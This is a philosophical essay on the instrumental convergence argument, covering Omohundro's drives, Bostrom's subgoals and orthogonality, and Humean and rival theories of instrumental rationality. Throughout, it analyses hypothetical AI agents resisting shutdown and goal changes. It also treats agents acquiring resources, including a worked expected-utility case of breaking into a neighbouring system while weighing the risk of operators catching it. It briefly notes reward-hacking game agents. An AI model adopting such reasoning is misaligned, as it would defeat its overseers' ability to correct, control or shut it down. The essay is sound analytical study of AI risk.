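# Instrumental rationality and the instrumental convergence argument: Humean assumptions and unattainable goals

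## What is the instrumental convergence argument?

The instrumental convergence argument concludes that advanced AI agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping their goals unchanged. A final goal, which some authors call a "terminal goal", is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is one that an agent pursues only because doing so helps with a final goal.

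An AI agent whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi would always have another digit to work on, because the decimal expansion of pi never ends. The agent doesn't value computers, electricity or its own existence for their own sake. But a faster computer would help it calculate more digits, and it couldn't calculate any if someone unplugged it, so hardware and staying plugged in are both useful to it. Both would still be useful if its goal were to make paperclips or count the grains of sand on a beach.

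If the argument works, people could predict part of what a powerful AI system would do without knowing its final goal, which is why the argument matters so much in debates about AI risk. The pi agent has no ill will toward anyone, but people might unplug it, and they use land and power that could go to computing. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom saw in this the beginnings of a case for fearing that machine superintelligence would, by default, end in catastrophe for humanity.

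Words like "want" and "goal" need not imply that a machine has a mind. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, treats them as metaphors that one can accept without deciding whether machines have minds. The argument requires only that a capable agent will act as if it had goals and beliefs.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's five subgoals

In his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would show the same few drives. They would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

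Omohundro's standard example was a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said that a robot that values only chess will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more games. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources. He assumed only that the system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it runs on neural networks or theorem provers. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) stated each drive as a conditional. For example, if your goal is to play good chess and more resources help you play better, "then you should try to get more resources." He granted that the pattern fails for some "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but thought such goals irrelevant to most real systems.

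Bostrom kept the idea but dropped the word "drive", which he thought suggested an inner urge that people feel and sometimes resist. Most people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Most later writers quote the version in Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, there are several things that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, whichever of many different goals it has and in many different situations. The thesis implies that these things, of which he named five, are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

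The first instrumental goal is self-preservation, because an agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists later. The pi agent, for example, can add more digits if its operators don't delete it. Bostrom does not claim that every agent will try to preserve the machine it runs on. Software can move to other machines and copy itself exactly, so losing one copy may not matter much to it.

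Bostrom considers goal preservation, which he calls goal-content integrity, even more fundamental. If programmers rewrite the pi agent so that it cares only about paperclips, it will calculate few digits next year. That is bad by the standard of its present goal, so the agent has a reason now to prevent the rewriting. It could accept deletion more readily than a change of goal, provided that a copy with the old goal carried on. Bostrom allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt a new goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because they would not otherwise make deals with it.

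The third item is cognitive enhancement, since a better reasoner finds better algorithms for computing pi. Bostrom qualifies this heavily. Information that will never affect an agent's decisions is worthless to it unless it values knowledge for its own sake, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. He cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

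Better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs. For the pi agent, that means more digits per unit of electricity. The agent must weigh this benefit against the resources needed to develop the technology and learn to use it.

Resources are the last item, and Bostrom makes his most far-reaching claim about them. Matter and energy can become computers, backup systems or defenses, so he doesn't think a modest amount would be enough for an agent with mature technology. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources after making them, so that it could repeatedly check the count and whether each paperclip met the specification. Each check would add less than the one before. Still, the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected value and using the resources didn't require giving up anything it valued. The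 argument depends heavily on that second condition.

### Any goal, at any level of intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. For example, an extremely intelligent agent could have the final goal of calculating pi. If the thesis is true, high intelligence does not guarantee sensible final goals, which makes the list of subgoals more alarming. There may be a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a very intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon make itself less intelligent.

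Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Someone who thinks wisdom includes caring about the right things can therefore accept the thesis and still say that the pi agent is not wise. Bostrom notes that David Hume's view of motivation supports the thesis, but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible, not which of them engineers are likely to build. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises this as a fair concern in *Instrumental Divergence*, since training a system for a task may well make it more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives.

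The case for worry uses both orthogonality and convergence. If orthogonality holds, we can't infer an agent's final goal from its intelligence. But convergence still lets us predict some of what the agent would seek, because the pi agent, the paperclip maker and the sand-grain counter would all seek computers and power.

### From helping to pursuing

Bostrom's statement of the thesis has two parts, joined by the word "implying". The first is about what would help an agent, and the second is about what agents are likely to do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls these Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that several things would raise the chances of an agent's final goal being achieved, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely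 to pursue those things.

Gallow had already drawn the same distinction under different names. His Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis is that things like power, technology and resources would probably be valuable for an agent to have. His Instrumental Convergence Thesis is that it will probably be instrumentally rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom uses the latter label for both claims. Gallow writes about what it is rational for agents to pursue, while Thorstad writes about what they will in fact pursue. These could differ, since a confused agent might not pursue what it is rational for it to pursue. Bostrom addresses this by focusing on superintelligent agents, which are more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons.

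Even an agent that never makes a mistake can rationally choose not to pursue something that would be useful to have. Gallow uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail. Whether to pursue something depends not only on how useful it would be to have, but also on what it would take to get it, the odds of success and what else one could be doing.

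We can state this point precisely using two terms from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Credence is an agent's degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, someone about to toss a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. For the pi agent, we can use the number of digits calculated. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the action would lead to that outcome.

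Suppose the pi agent will calculate 1 million digits if it carries on as it is, and 1.8 million if it gets a second computer. To get one, it has to break into a neighboring system, and if its operators catch it, they will shut it down at 0.1 million. If its credence that the break-in will succeed is 0.5, the expected utility of trying is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 million digits, which is less than 1 million, so the agent does better not to try. If its credence is 0.6, the expected utility is 1.12 million, and the agent does better to try. Goal Realization is true of the second computer in both cases, because it would add the same number of digits, but whether the agent pursues it depends on how likely the agent thinks the break-in is to succeed.

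Proponents of the argument know this. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, warns that showing a strategy to be better than doing nothing does not show it to be convergent. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveler to San Francisco, but buying it makes no sense if another seller charges $400. So a convergent strategy has to beat the alternatives for most goals, and Arbital suggests 90 percent as an arbitrary threshold for "most". The entry adds that this is easier to believe of a broad strategy than of a narrow one. "Acquire resources" has few serious alternatives, whereas "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" has many. This is a reasonable defense of the broad claim, but a claim that broad is less useful for prediction, because "acquiring resources" describes both an agent that rents a little more computing time and one that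 seizes a power grid.

Another reply is that a superintelligent agent would face lower costs in everything it did. Gallow reports hearing this in conversation and rejects it. A cost, he says, is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes that the costs will be low has assumed something about the agent's desires, and orthogonality was supposed to rule out such assumptions. He is right about costs that consist in the agent's disliking something. But part of the pi agent's cost in the example was the risk of getting caught, and a more skillful burglar runs less of that risk whatever it wants. Bostrom does argue about costs when he discusses resources. Once an agent can build self-reproducing space probes, he writes, a single successful launch could open up a large part of the observable universe, so even a small gain would justify the launch. His discussion is more cautious than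 the official sentence that precedes it, since he concedes that agents without such technology, or in competition with others of similar power, may often find expansion not worthwhile.

Thorstad argues that an agent with several final goals may turn down a subgoal that would serve one of them very well. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The pi agent has no such competing concerns, which makes it a convenient example for defenders of the argument. It gives up a chance of more hardware only when trying for it would mean computing fewer digits. Thorstad also notes that several later writers, including Leonard Dung, Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, define instrumental convergence as the helping claim alone, so the claim that agents will pursue these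 subgoals must be assumed or argued for separately.

### Wanting and intending

Everyday psychology has a similar gap between desire and intention. Malle and Knobe (2001) describe a woman named Lisa who wonders whether a man merely wishes to propose to her or has decided to. English speakers use "wish", "hope" and "want" for desires, and "decide", "plan" and "intend" for intentions. A desire inclines a person toward something, while an intention settles what she is going to do, at least until she reconsiders.

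Some philosophers have tried to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman thinks this is a mistake. He points out that people often settle on plans well ahead of time, and that they sometimes have to choose between options they find equally attractive. For example, a buyer might want two computers equally but be able to afford only one. When she decides on the computer on the left, her desires are still equal, but she now intends to buy that one and can start to plan around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) likewise treats an intention as more than the strongest desire of the moment, because an intention involves a commitment to act.

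The pi agent's desire for a second computer might be only a preference, meaning that the agent ranks a future with the extra machine above one without it. It can have this preference without acting on it. To pursue the computer, it must commit itself to steps that would secure one. Because "goal" can mean either the preference or the commitment, a writer can move from what an agent would like to have to what it is going to do without noticing the change.

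### What kind of "should"?

Everything so far has relied on the idea that an agent with a goal should take suitable means to it, which philosophers call instrumental rationality. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to do nothing toward quitting. The example is uncontroversial, but there is much less agreement on why doing nothing is irrational, and the answer affects how much Omohundro's "then you should" can support.

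Instrumental rationality can mean coherence among an agent's own attitudes, or it can mean doing what the agent has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates the two with the example of a drinker who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If she intends to mix the contents with tonic and drink them, her attitudes are coherent, but she has no reason to do it on a theory that ties her reasons to what would actually satisfy her desires.

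Omohundro himself relied on economics. In his conference talk he appealed to the expected utility theorem, which he took to show that any agent must act as if it maximized expected utility or else be open to exploitation. He gave the example of a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy without improving her position. Bostrom worried less about incoherence. He pointed out that an agent may have little to gain from correcting its inconsistent beliefs if it does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them.

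It is an open question which theory of instrumental rationality implies that a rational agent would pursue the usual subgoals, given its goal. The obvious candidate is a Humean theory, on which rationality is coherence between desires and beliefs about means, and no final goal is itself irrational. The argument may need that theory, or weaker assumptions may be enough. Even if the Humean theory is true, it may not imply that the agent would pursue these subgoals.

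A further difficulty arises when an agent knows that its goal is unattainable. The agent that calculates digits of pi will never finish, but every digit counts as progress. A different agent might want only to write down the last digit of pi. There is no last digit, and an agent good enough at mathematics will know this. Neither more computers nor another thousand years of operation would raise its chances. According to Bostrom's thesis, an agent would seek such things because they increase its chances of achieving its goal. This leaves open whether an agent that knows its chances will stay at zero whatever it does has any reason to resist being unplugged.

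## Does the argument depend on a Humean view of reason?

People use the word "Humean" for three different views about action and reason, and the instrumental convergence argument may need one of them but not the others. The Humean theory of motivation is the psychological claim that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. A woman who believes her kitchen is on fire will run outside only if she also wants something, such as to stay alive.

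The desire-based theory of reasons is about what people have reason to do, whether or not they do it. Its simplest form implies that a person ought to do whatever would best satisfy her strongest present desires, taken as a whole. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, describes the larger Humean project as an attempt to explain "ought" itself as a product of desires and aversions. Rationalists, who follow Kant, take "ought" to express a command of reason that doesn't depend on what anyone desires.

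Instrumentalism is the view that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality. If it is true, a person can be irrational in how she pursues her final goals, but not in having them. It would be too strong to say that failing to take the means to one's ends is the only kind of practical incoherence, since a man who intends to spend Saturday in both Boston and Denver, knowing that he can't, is incoherent too. Nor can instrumentalists say that the only truth about reasons is that they pass from ends to means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality points out that there would then be no reasons for ends, and so nothing to pass on. People often use "instrumentalism" to mean just the desire-based theory, which gives reasons a starting point by tying them to a person's desires.

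The same entry gives the example of a madman who wants more than anything to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a button will do it. On the desire-based theory, he ought to press it. On a value-based theory, which ties people's reasons to what is worth achieving rather than to what they want, presumably he ought not to. Someone who holds a value-based theory can still accept the Humean theory of motivation. She would think the madman has excellent reasons not to press the button, but that learning about them won't stop him unless he also wants something a nuclear war would destroy.

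Writers on AI safety sometimes conflate these views. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, connect the orthogonality thesis with Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, which they restate as a prediction that a highly capable AI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals, "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless." But Hume's remark was about what reasoning can establish. A badly built machine might decide that its goal was pointless even if no reasoning could show this. A machine might also keep a goal that reasoning could show to be pointless, because it never did the reasoning or didn't care about the result.

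### Was Hume a Humean?

Hume may not have been an instrumentalist. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger, which sounds like the claim that no final goal is irrational. But he also wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own acknowledged lesser good to one's greater good. And he thought that when someone chooses the wrong means because of a false belief, only the belief is unreasonable.

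In *Was Hume a Humean?*, Millgram (1995) argues that Hume rejected practical reasoning altogether, including reasoning from ends to means. As Millgram reconstructs the argument, reason deals only with truth and falsehood. A passion doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false, and reason can neither endorse nor oppose it. Suppose a man wants a persimmon and concludes that he can get one from the top of the refrigerator. He has no competing desires, but he feels no inclination to fetch it. On Millgram's reading, Hume would say that the man is making no mistake. Most people would want to fetch the persimmon, but only because they happen to be built that way. Several other philosophers also read Hume as a skeptic about practical reason, although Kieran Setiya has argued against this reading.

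This kind of skepticism is hard to accept as an account of instrumental rationality. The philosopher John Broome imagines a guest in a burning hotel who knows that the only way out is through an open window. The guest intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. He has no false beliefs, so Hume would have to say either that the case is impossible or that the guest is not irrational.

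The skeptical reading of Hume is still nearly as useful as the instrumentalist one for predicting what an AI will do. On the skeptical view, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi makes no mistake when it fails to want a second computer. But if its desires respond to its beliefs about means as most people's do, it will want the computer anyway. Millgram thinks it unsurprising that evolution produced this responsiveness, since organisms with it are likely to do better than those without it. Engineers also have a reason to build it into an AI, because nobody would pay for a system that worked out how to do its job but didn't act on the answer.

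### Which steps use a Humean view?

The argument starts from an agent that is very intelligent and wants only to calculate pi. The Humean theory of motivation helps to show that such an agent is possible. It rules out the suggestion that the agent would inevitably come to believe its goal was worthless and that this belief would be enough to change what it wanted. Instrumentalism helps less because machines can be irrational. If instrumentalism is false, wanting only to calculate pi may be irrational, but a machine could still want that.

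The argument also depends on the claims that more computers would produce more digits, which is a fact about computers, and that a highly intelligent agent would notice this. Neither claim depends on which theory of reason is correct.

The difficult step is from the agent noticing that more computers would help to the agent trying to get them. On the desire-based theory, the agent has a reason to get them because they would help to satisfy its desire. This could explain Omohundro's claim that the agent "should" try. But to conclude that it will try, we must also assume that it does what it has reason to do. Alternatively, we could leave out reasons and assume that the agent does whatever it believes will produce the most digits.

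Finally, the prediction requires that nothing else hold the agent back. Suppose morality forbids it to take over other people's power stations. An instrumentalist would deny that this makes taking them irrational, but the prediction doesn't depend on that denial. A firm believer in objective moral requirements could agree that the agent will take the power stations, provided she thinks it will be indifferent to those requirements.

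### Orthogonality without Hume

Bostrom similarly thinks that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from the Humean theory of motivation but does not presuppose it. On the Humean theory, beliefs alone can't motivate. If that is right, it answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would be bound to acquire certain beliefs that would give it new motives, such as the belief that covering a planet with computers to calculate pi is a terrible waste.

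Bostrom offers three ways the thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate. One is that an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive its beliefs produced. The pi agent could feel some pull toward stopping, as a smoker feels some pull toward quitting, and carry on because it wanted digits more. This seems possible, but such an agent has two sources of motivation, so it is less predictable than an agent that cares about only one thing. We could expect it to seize hardware only if its desire for digits outweighed any motive from its beliefs whenever the two conflicted.

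Another possibility is that high intelligence doesn't bring the relevant beliefs with it. An agent might learn a great deal of mathematics and engineering without forming a view about what is worth doing. An agent that has to deal with people would need to know what its operators consider wrong to predict when they will unplug it. But it could know that they consider theft wrong without believing so itself, just as an anthropologist can know a society's taboos without sharing them.

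Finally, Bostrom suggests that engineers might build something so alien that it has no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires. He would more neutrally call it an "optimization process". A theory of how beliefs and desires produce action wouldn't apply to such a system, but neither would much of the theory of instrumental rationality. Means-end coherence, for example, is the requirement not to intend an end, believe that one will achieve it only by intending some means, and yet fail to intend that means. A system without intentions or beliefs can't violate this requirement or comply with it. It might still gather resources, but we would have to explain this by how it searches for actions rather than by what rationality requires.

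Bostrom even allows that there might be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. He argues that an agent could still be superb at finding means to its ends while lacking whatever faculty is needed to fully understand morality.

### Can a prediction do without a theory of reasons?

Bostrom can say this because by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He distinguishes this from rationality using Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those on future Tuesdays, which don't matter to him at all. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't take sides, because the man might still plan extremely well. He could arrange all his dental work for Tuesdays, at the lowest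 price and with no anesthetic, and he would count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Bostrom chose this sense because he wanted to predict what different kinds of systems would do. A machine may fall short of a philosopher's standard of rationality and still be very powerful. If the argument is only about what intelligent machines will do, it might seem to need no theory of what they have reason to do.

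This is mostly right, but it doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence alone. Skill at finding means is different from a tendency to use them. A locksmith may know how to open every door on her street without opening any of them. The definition that Everitt and his co-authors adopt, on which intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", also describes an ability.

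One might try to fill the gap by giving the agent an extra goal of taking the means to its other goals. A puzzle by Lewis Carroll suggests why this would fail. In it, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the original premises are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise still doesn't accept the conclusion, and more premises won't help, because his trouble is that he doesn't draw conclusions from premises. Similarly, an agent that doesn't take the means to its goals won't take the means to the extra goal either.

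The philosopher James Dreier concludes from the practical version of the puzzle that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this follows. Even if nobody can have practical reasons without being disposed to take means to ends, this doesn't tell us what anyone's reasons are. For machines, the puzzle does show that taking means to ends has to be part of how an agent operates. Engineers can't supply it by adding a goal to the agent's list.

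Bostrom still writes of reasons when he says he expects greater intelligence to make an agent better at spotting its "true instrumental reasons". Someone with a value-based theory could object that there is no true reason to turn a city into computers for the sake of pi. But we can state what Bostrom's argument needs without using the word "reason". A more intelligent agent is more likely to be right about which actions would produce more digits, and it does what it believes would produce more digits. The second claim is about how the agent works. It is true of the pi agent because we imagined it that way, but we would need evidence that it is true of a real machine. Bostrom himself allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain, and acquiring power might be one of the exceptions.

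### Must the end be good?

The normative claim that an agent ought to take the means to its ends faces more serious opposition. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008; first published 1997), Korsgaard argues that reason can't require us to take means unless it also requires us to have certain ends.

Korsgaard objects that the Humean account can't explain how the instrumental principle guides anyone. Suppose a man's ends are just whatever he is in fact going to pursue. He claims he wants to get fit, but he never exercises. Then it seems fitness was never one of his ends, so he hasn't failed to take the means to an end. If we treated every failure this way, nobody could ever violate the principle, and it would give no guidance. To criticize him, we have to think of him as committed to getting fit even on the days when he doesn't feel like it. Korsgaard thinks this commitment requires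 him to see fitness as something he has reason to pursue. She concludes in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone" and that there must also be principles that direct us to adopt certain ends.

If Korsgaard is right, an instrumentalist can't consistently say that the pi agent ought to get more computers, because instrumentalism leaves out the principles about ends that would make sense of this "ought". Her view seems to leave room for an agent that wrongly considers pi supremely important. An agent that pursues a goal without thinking it good at all is a harder case for her view. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, uses "cleverness" for skill in pursuing ends like this, and counts it as an advantage of his approach that it can make sense of such cleverness. A superintelligent pi agent may well be clever in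 this way, with no opinion about whether pi is worth calculating.

Humeans can also deny that the norm exists. Rationalists often argue that if people ought to take the means to their ends regardless of what they desire, then at least one norm doesn't depend on desire, and there is no principled way to exclude others, such as moral ones. Finlay replies in *Against All Reason?* that there is no such norm. He argues that a satisfactory version must be one that agents could violate but could reasonably be expected to follow. He finds versions that meet each condition but none that meets both. If he is right, Humeans can keep their theory of "ought" and escape the rationalist's argument, but then they can't appeal to a general norm of instrumental reason to explain why every agent must seek resources.

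Value-based theories raise a different problem. Suppose a college could improve its policy only by a unanimous vote, and one old don resists any change. Killing him is a necessary means to a good end. Some philosophers deny that anyone has any reason to kill him. Others reply that there is a tiny reason, which sounds absurd to mention only because the reasons against murder are so much stronger. On either view, the goodness of the end doesn't settle whether one ought to take the means. The pi agent has a weaker case than the college reformers, since few people would think calculating more digits of pi is valuable enough to justify seizing a city's power supply.

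But the madman would still press his button, and the button would still work, even though he has no good reason to press it. Korsgaard and the value theorists give us grounds to doubt that a rational agent ought to pursue the usual subgoals, but a machine could pursue them anyway. To challenge the prediction, they would also have to claim that a superintelligent machine would recognize what it really had reason to do, and would do it.

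### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a version of this challenge. They reconstruct the standard case for worry as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction. They think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. To get out of human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, but more of it. The claim about goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes its meaning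 between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

The objection affects instrumental convergence because a machine has to think quite broadly to arrive at the usual subgoals. A program that plays the board game Go considers moves on a board. To realize that it won't win if someone turns it off, it has to consider its power supply, its operators and much else outside the game. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to take a wider view of the problem as a feature of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a child may similarly realize that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

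Suppose a Go machine can take a wide enough view to see that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also see that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think defenders of the standard argument draw an arbitrary line between the thoughts the machine can have and the ones it can't.

The line isn't arbitrary if it separates the thoughts a machine is likely to act on from those it isn't. A machine trying to win at Go can use the thought that someone might turn it off. It can also consider the thought that promises matter, but that won't help it win unless it needs someone's trust. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent machine could consider any proposition that humans can, but adds that considering a proposition is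 different from concluding that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" just means fewer wins at Go, then killing all humans doesn't have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, and an intelligent Go machine won't believe that it does.

Häggström recognizes that this reply defines value in terms of the machine's own goal, which a moral realist, someone who believes in objective moral truths, would reject. He thinks morality would stop the machine only if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and any such agent that learned it would act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it, but he concedes that most of his defense would fail if it were true, and that his assumption of a stable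 final goal is partly circular as a reply to someone who accepts the Tall Order.

Anyone who accepts the Humean theory of motivation has to reject the Tall Order, because the Tall Order would allow a moral belief to move a machine that had no desire to do right. But rejecting the Humean theory isn't enough to establish the Tall Order, because beliefs might sometimes move agents to act without moving every agent, or without moving them strongly enough to give up Go.

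### Understanding morality and caring about it

Müller and Cannon consider the reply that an AI might know what is right but have no motivation to do it. They wonder whether moral insight without motivation is possible, and suggest that such an AI might have no motivation at all. The second worry seems misplaced, because an AI that doesn't care about morality could still care about Go.

Dung develops the reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. He grants that a superintelligence might be better than any human at working out what it morally ought to do, and might write excellent ethics papers. But the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and an agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips has no motive to replace that goal with a better one. It may be able to reconsider its goal, but changing it will rarely lead to more paperclips.

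Dung gives the same answer to the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely linked to learning to respond to evidence in general. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, it might be hard to remove a machine's moral abilities without damaging the rest of its intelligence. But Dung can accept this, since a machine could be able to recognize moral considerations without wanting to act on them.

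His reasoning depends on the assumption that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to a goal the system already has. This is close to the Humean theory of motivation, applied to machines. Bostrom may be right that the orthogonality thesis doesn't presuppose that theory, but this defense of the thesis nearly does. Someone who thinks moral beliefs can create new desires has no reason to grant the assumption.

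Dung also replies to people who reject it because they accept moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated, or has a reason, to do it. In a 2020 survey that he cites, about 41 percent of philosophers who specialize in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward internalism, and about 65 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism. Dung points out that internalists make a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Suppose a professor of ethics gives good moral advice but is completely unmoved by it. Internalists don't usually deny that she could exist, but they deny that she is making sincere moral judgments when she says "I ought to". Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists will conclude that it didn't really judge killing to be wrong, which Dung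 says is "not comforting".

People sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them, so Dung needs to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that final goals may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. The comparison isn't entirely convincing, because hunger strikers refuse food for something they consider more important, although they stay hungry. He also suggests that machines acquire their goals differently from humans, and he has some evidence for this. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to get as much as it can of a numerical reward that its developers define. Developers can train systems to become very good at collecting almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some video game agents have learned to move in circles forever because this earned more reward than playing the game as intended.

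This evidence concerns how engineers build machines, so it supports orthogonality without any Humean theory. But Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems from just any reward, and whether the reasoning extends to systems trained in other ways. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who treat it as a claim about which agents are likely exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

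### Is convergence a fact about plans?

Some people who work on AI safety think this attention to the agent's motives is unnecessary because convergence is a fact about plans. Suppose we could list every plan that would succeed at something extremely difficult, such as calculating more digits of pi than all of today's computers could manage in a million years. Most of these plans might involve taking control of a huge amount of hardware and making sure nobody switched it off. This would be true whoever wrote the list, so it seems we could predict dangerous behavior without assuming anything about an AI's psychology.

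Others reply that a list of plans doesn't determine which plan an agent will choose. Suppose 1,000 plans would succeed and 990 of them involve stealing computers. An agent that picks at random has a 99 percent chance of picking a plan that involves theft, while an agent that first discards every such plan will pick one of the other 10. Picking at random is also a way of choosing, so even the claim that a typical successful plan is dangerous assumes something about how an agent selects plans. That claim also differs from Bostrom's thesis, which is about what agents with many different goals would do, rather than the many ways of achieving one goal.

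The suggestion is partly right, because the world determines which plans would work and how much harder the harmless ones are. If every successful plan involved theft, any agent would have to steal to succeed, whatever its psychology. In less extreme cases, an agent may have to accept a lower chance of success to stay honest, and whether it does depends on the agent.

The prediction therefore needs an assumption about how the agent chooses, for example that it ranks plans almost entirely by how many digits of pi they would produce. A Humean, a Kantian and a value theorist could all accept this assumption and expect the machine to try to acquire computers, while disagreeing about whether it has any reason to.

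## Does means-end coherence require an agent to pursue the usual subgoals?

Means-end coherence rarely requires an agent to seek computers, power or its own survival. An agent is incoherent at a given moment if it intends an end, believes it will achieve that end only if it intends at that moment to take a certain means, and doesn't intend to take it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers largely agree that anyone in this state violates some requirement, but they disagree about what the requirement is.

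Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, describes a swimmer who has decided to race tomorrow. He believes that he can't race unless he intends to register online, and the registration window is about to close, but he still doesn't intend to register. He is incoherent even though he hasn't yet done anything about the race.

The belief has to be this specific because a looser requirement would fault people who have made no mistake. A traveler who intends to go to Alaska may believe that a flight would get her there but plan to go by sea because it is cheaper. She is coherent, and would be incoherent only if she refused to fly while believing that flying was necessary.

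Means-end coherence also requires an agent to intend a means only if she believes that *intending* it is necessary, not just that the means itself is. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth may believe that she can't do it without causing pain. She doesn't have to intend the pain, because the tooth will come out either way. But she does have to intend to use her instruments, since she won't use them by accident.

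Finally, the agent must believe that it needs to intend the means now. A new doctoral student knows that she won't get her degree unless she eventually intends to submit some paperwork. She needn't intend this in her first year, because she can trust herself to form the intention when the time comes. The philosopher Joseph Raz infers from restrictions like these that people may very rarely have the opportunity to be means-end incoherent.

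For the agent that calculates digits of pi, extra computers are usually like the flight to Alaska. They would help, but the agent can coherently ignore them because it can calculate more digits on the machine it has. Even if it needs more hardware to reach some target, it might be able to buy, borrow or rent some. Coherence would require it to steal a computer only if it believed nothing else would work, and perhaps not even then.

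Self-preservation seems more likely to be necessary, since the agent can't calculate anything when it is switched off. But its survival may not depend on what it intends. If its operators will keep it running anyway, the agent can expect to reach its target without intending to survive. It can also wait to form that intention until someone threatens to unplug it, although waiting raises harder problems when the agent might lose its goal in the meantime. Means-end coherence bears on shutdown only if the agent believes that it will fail at something it intends unless it now intends to stay on.

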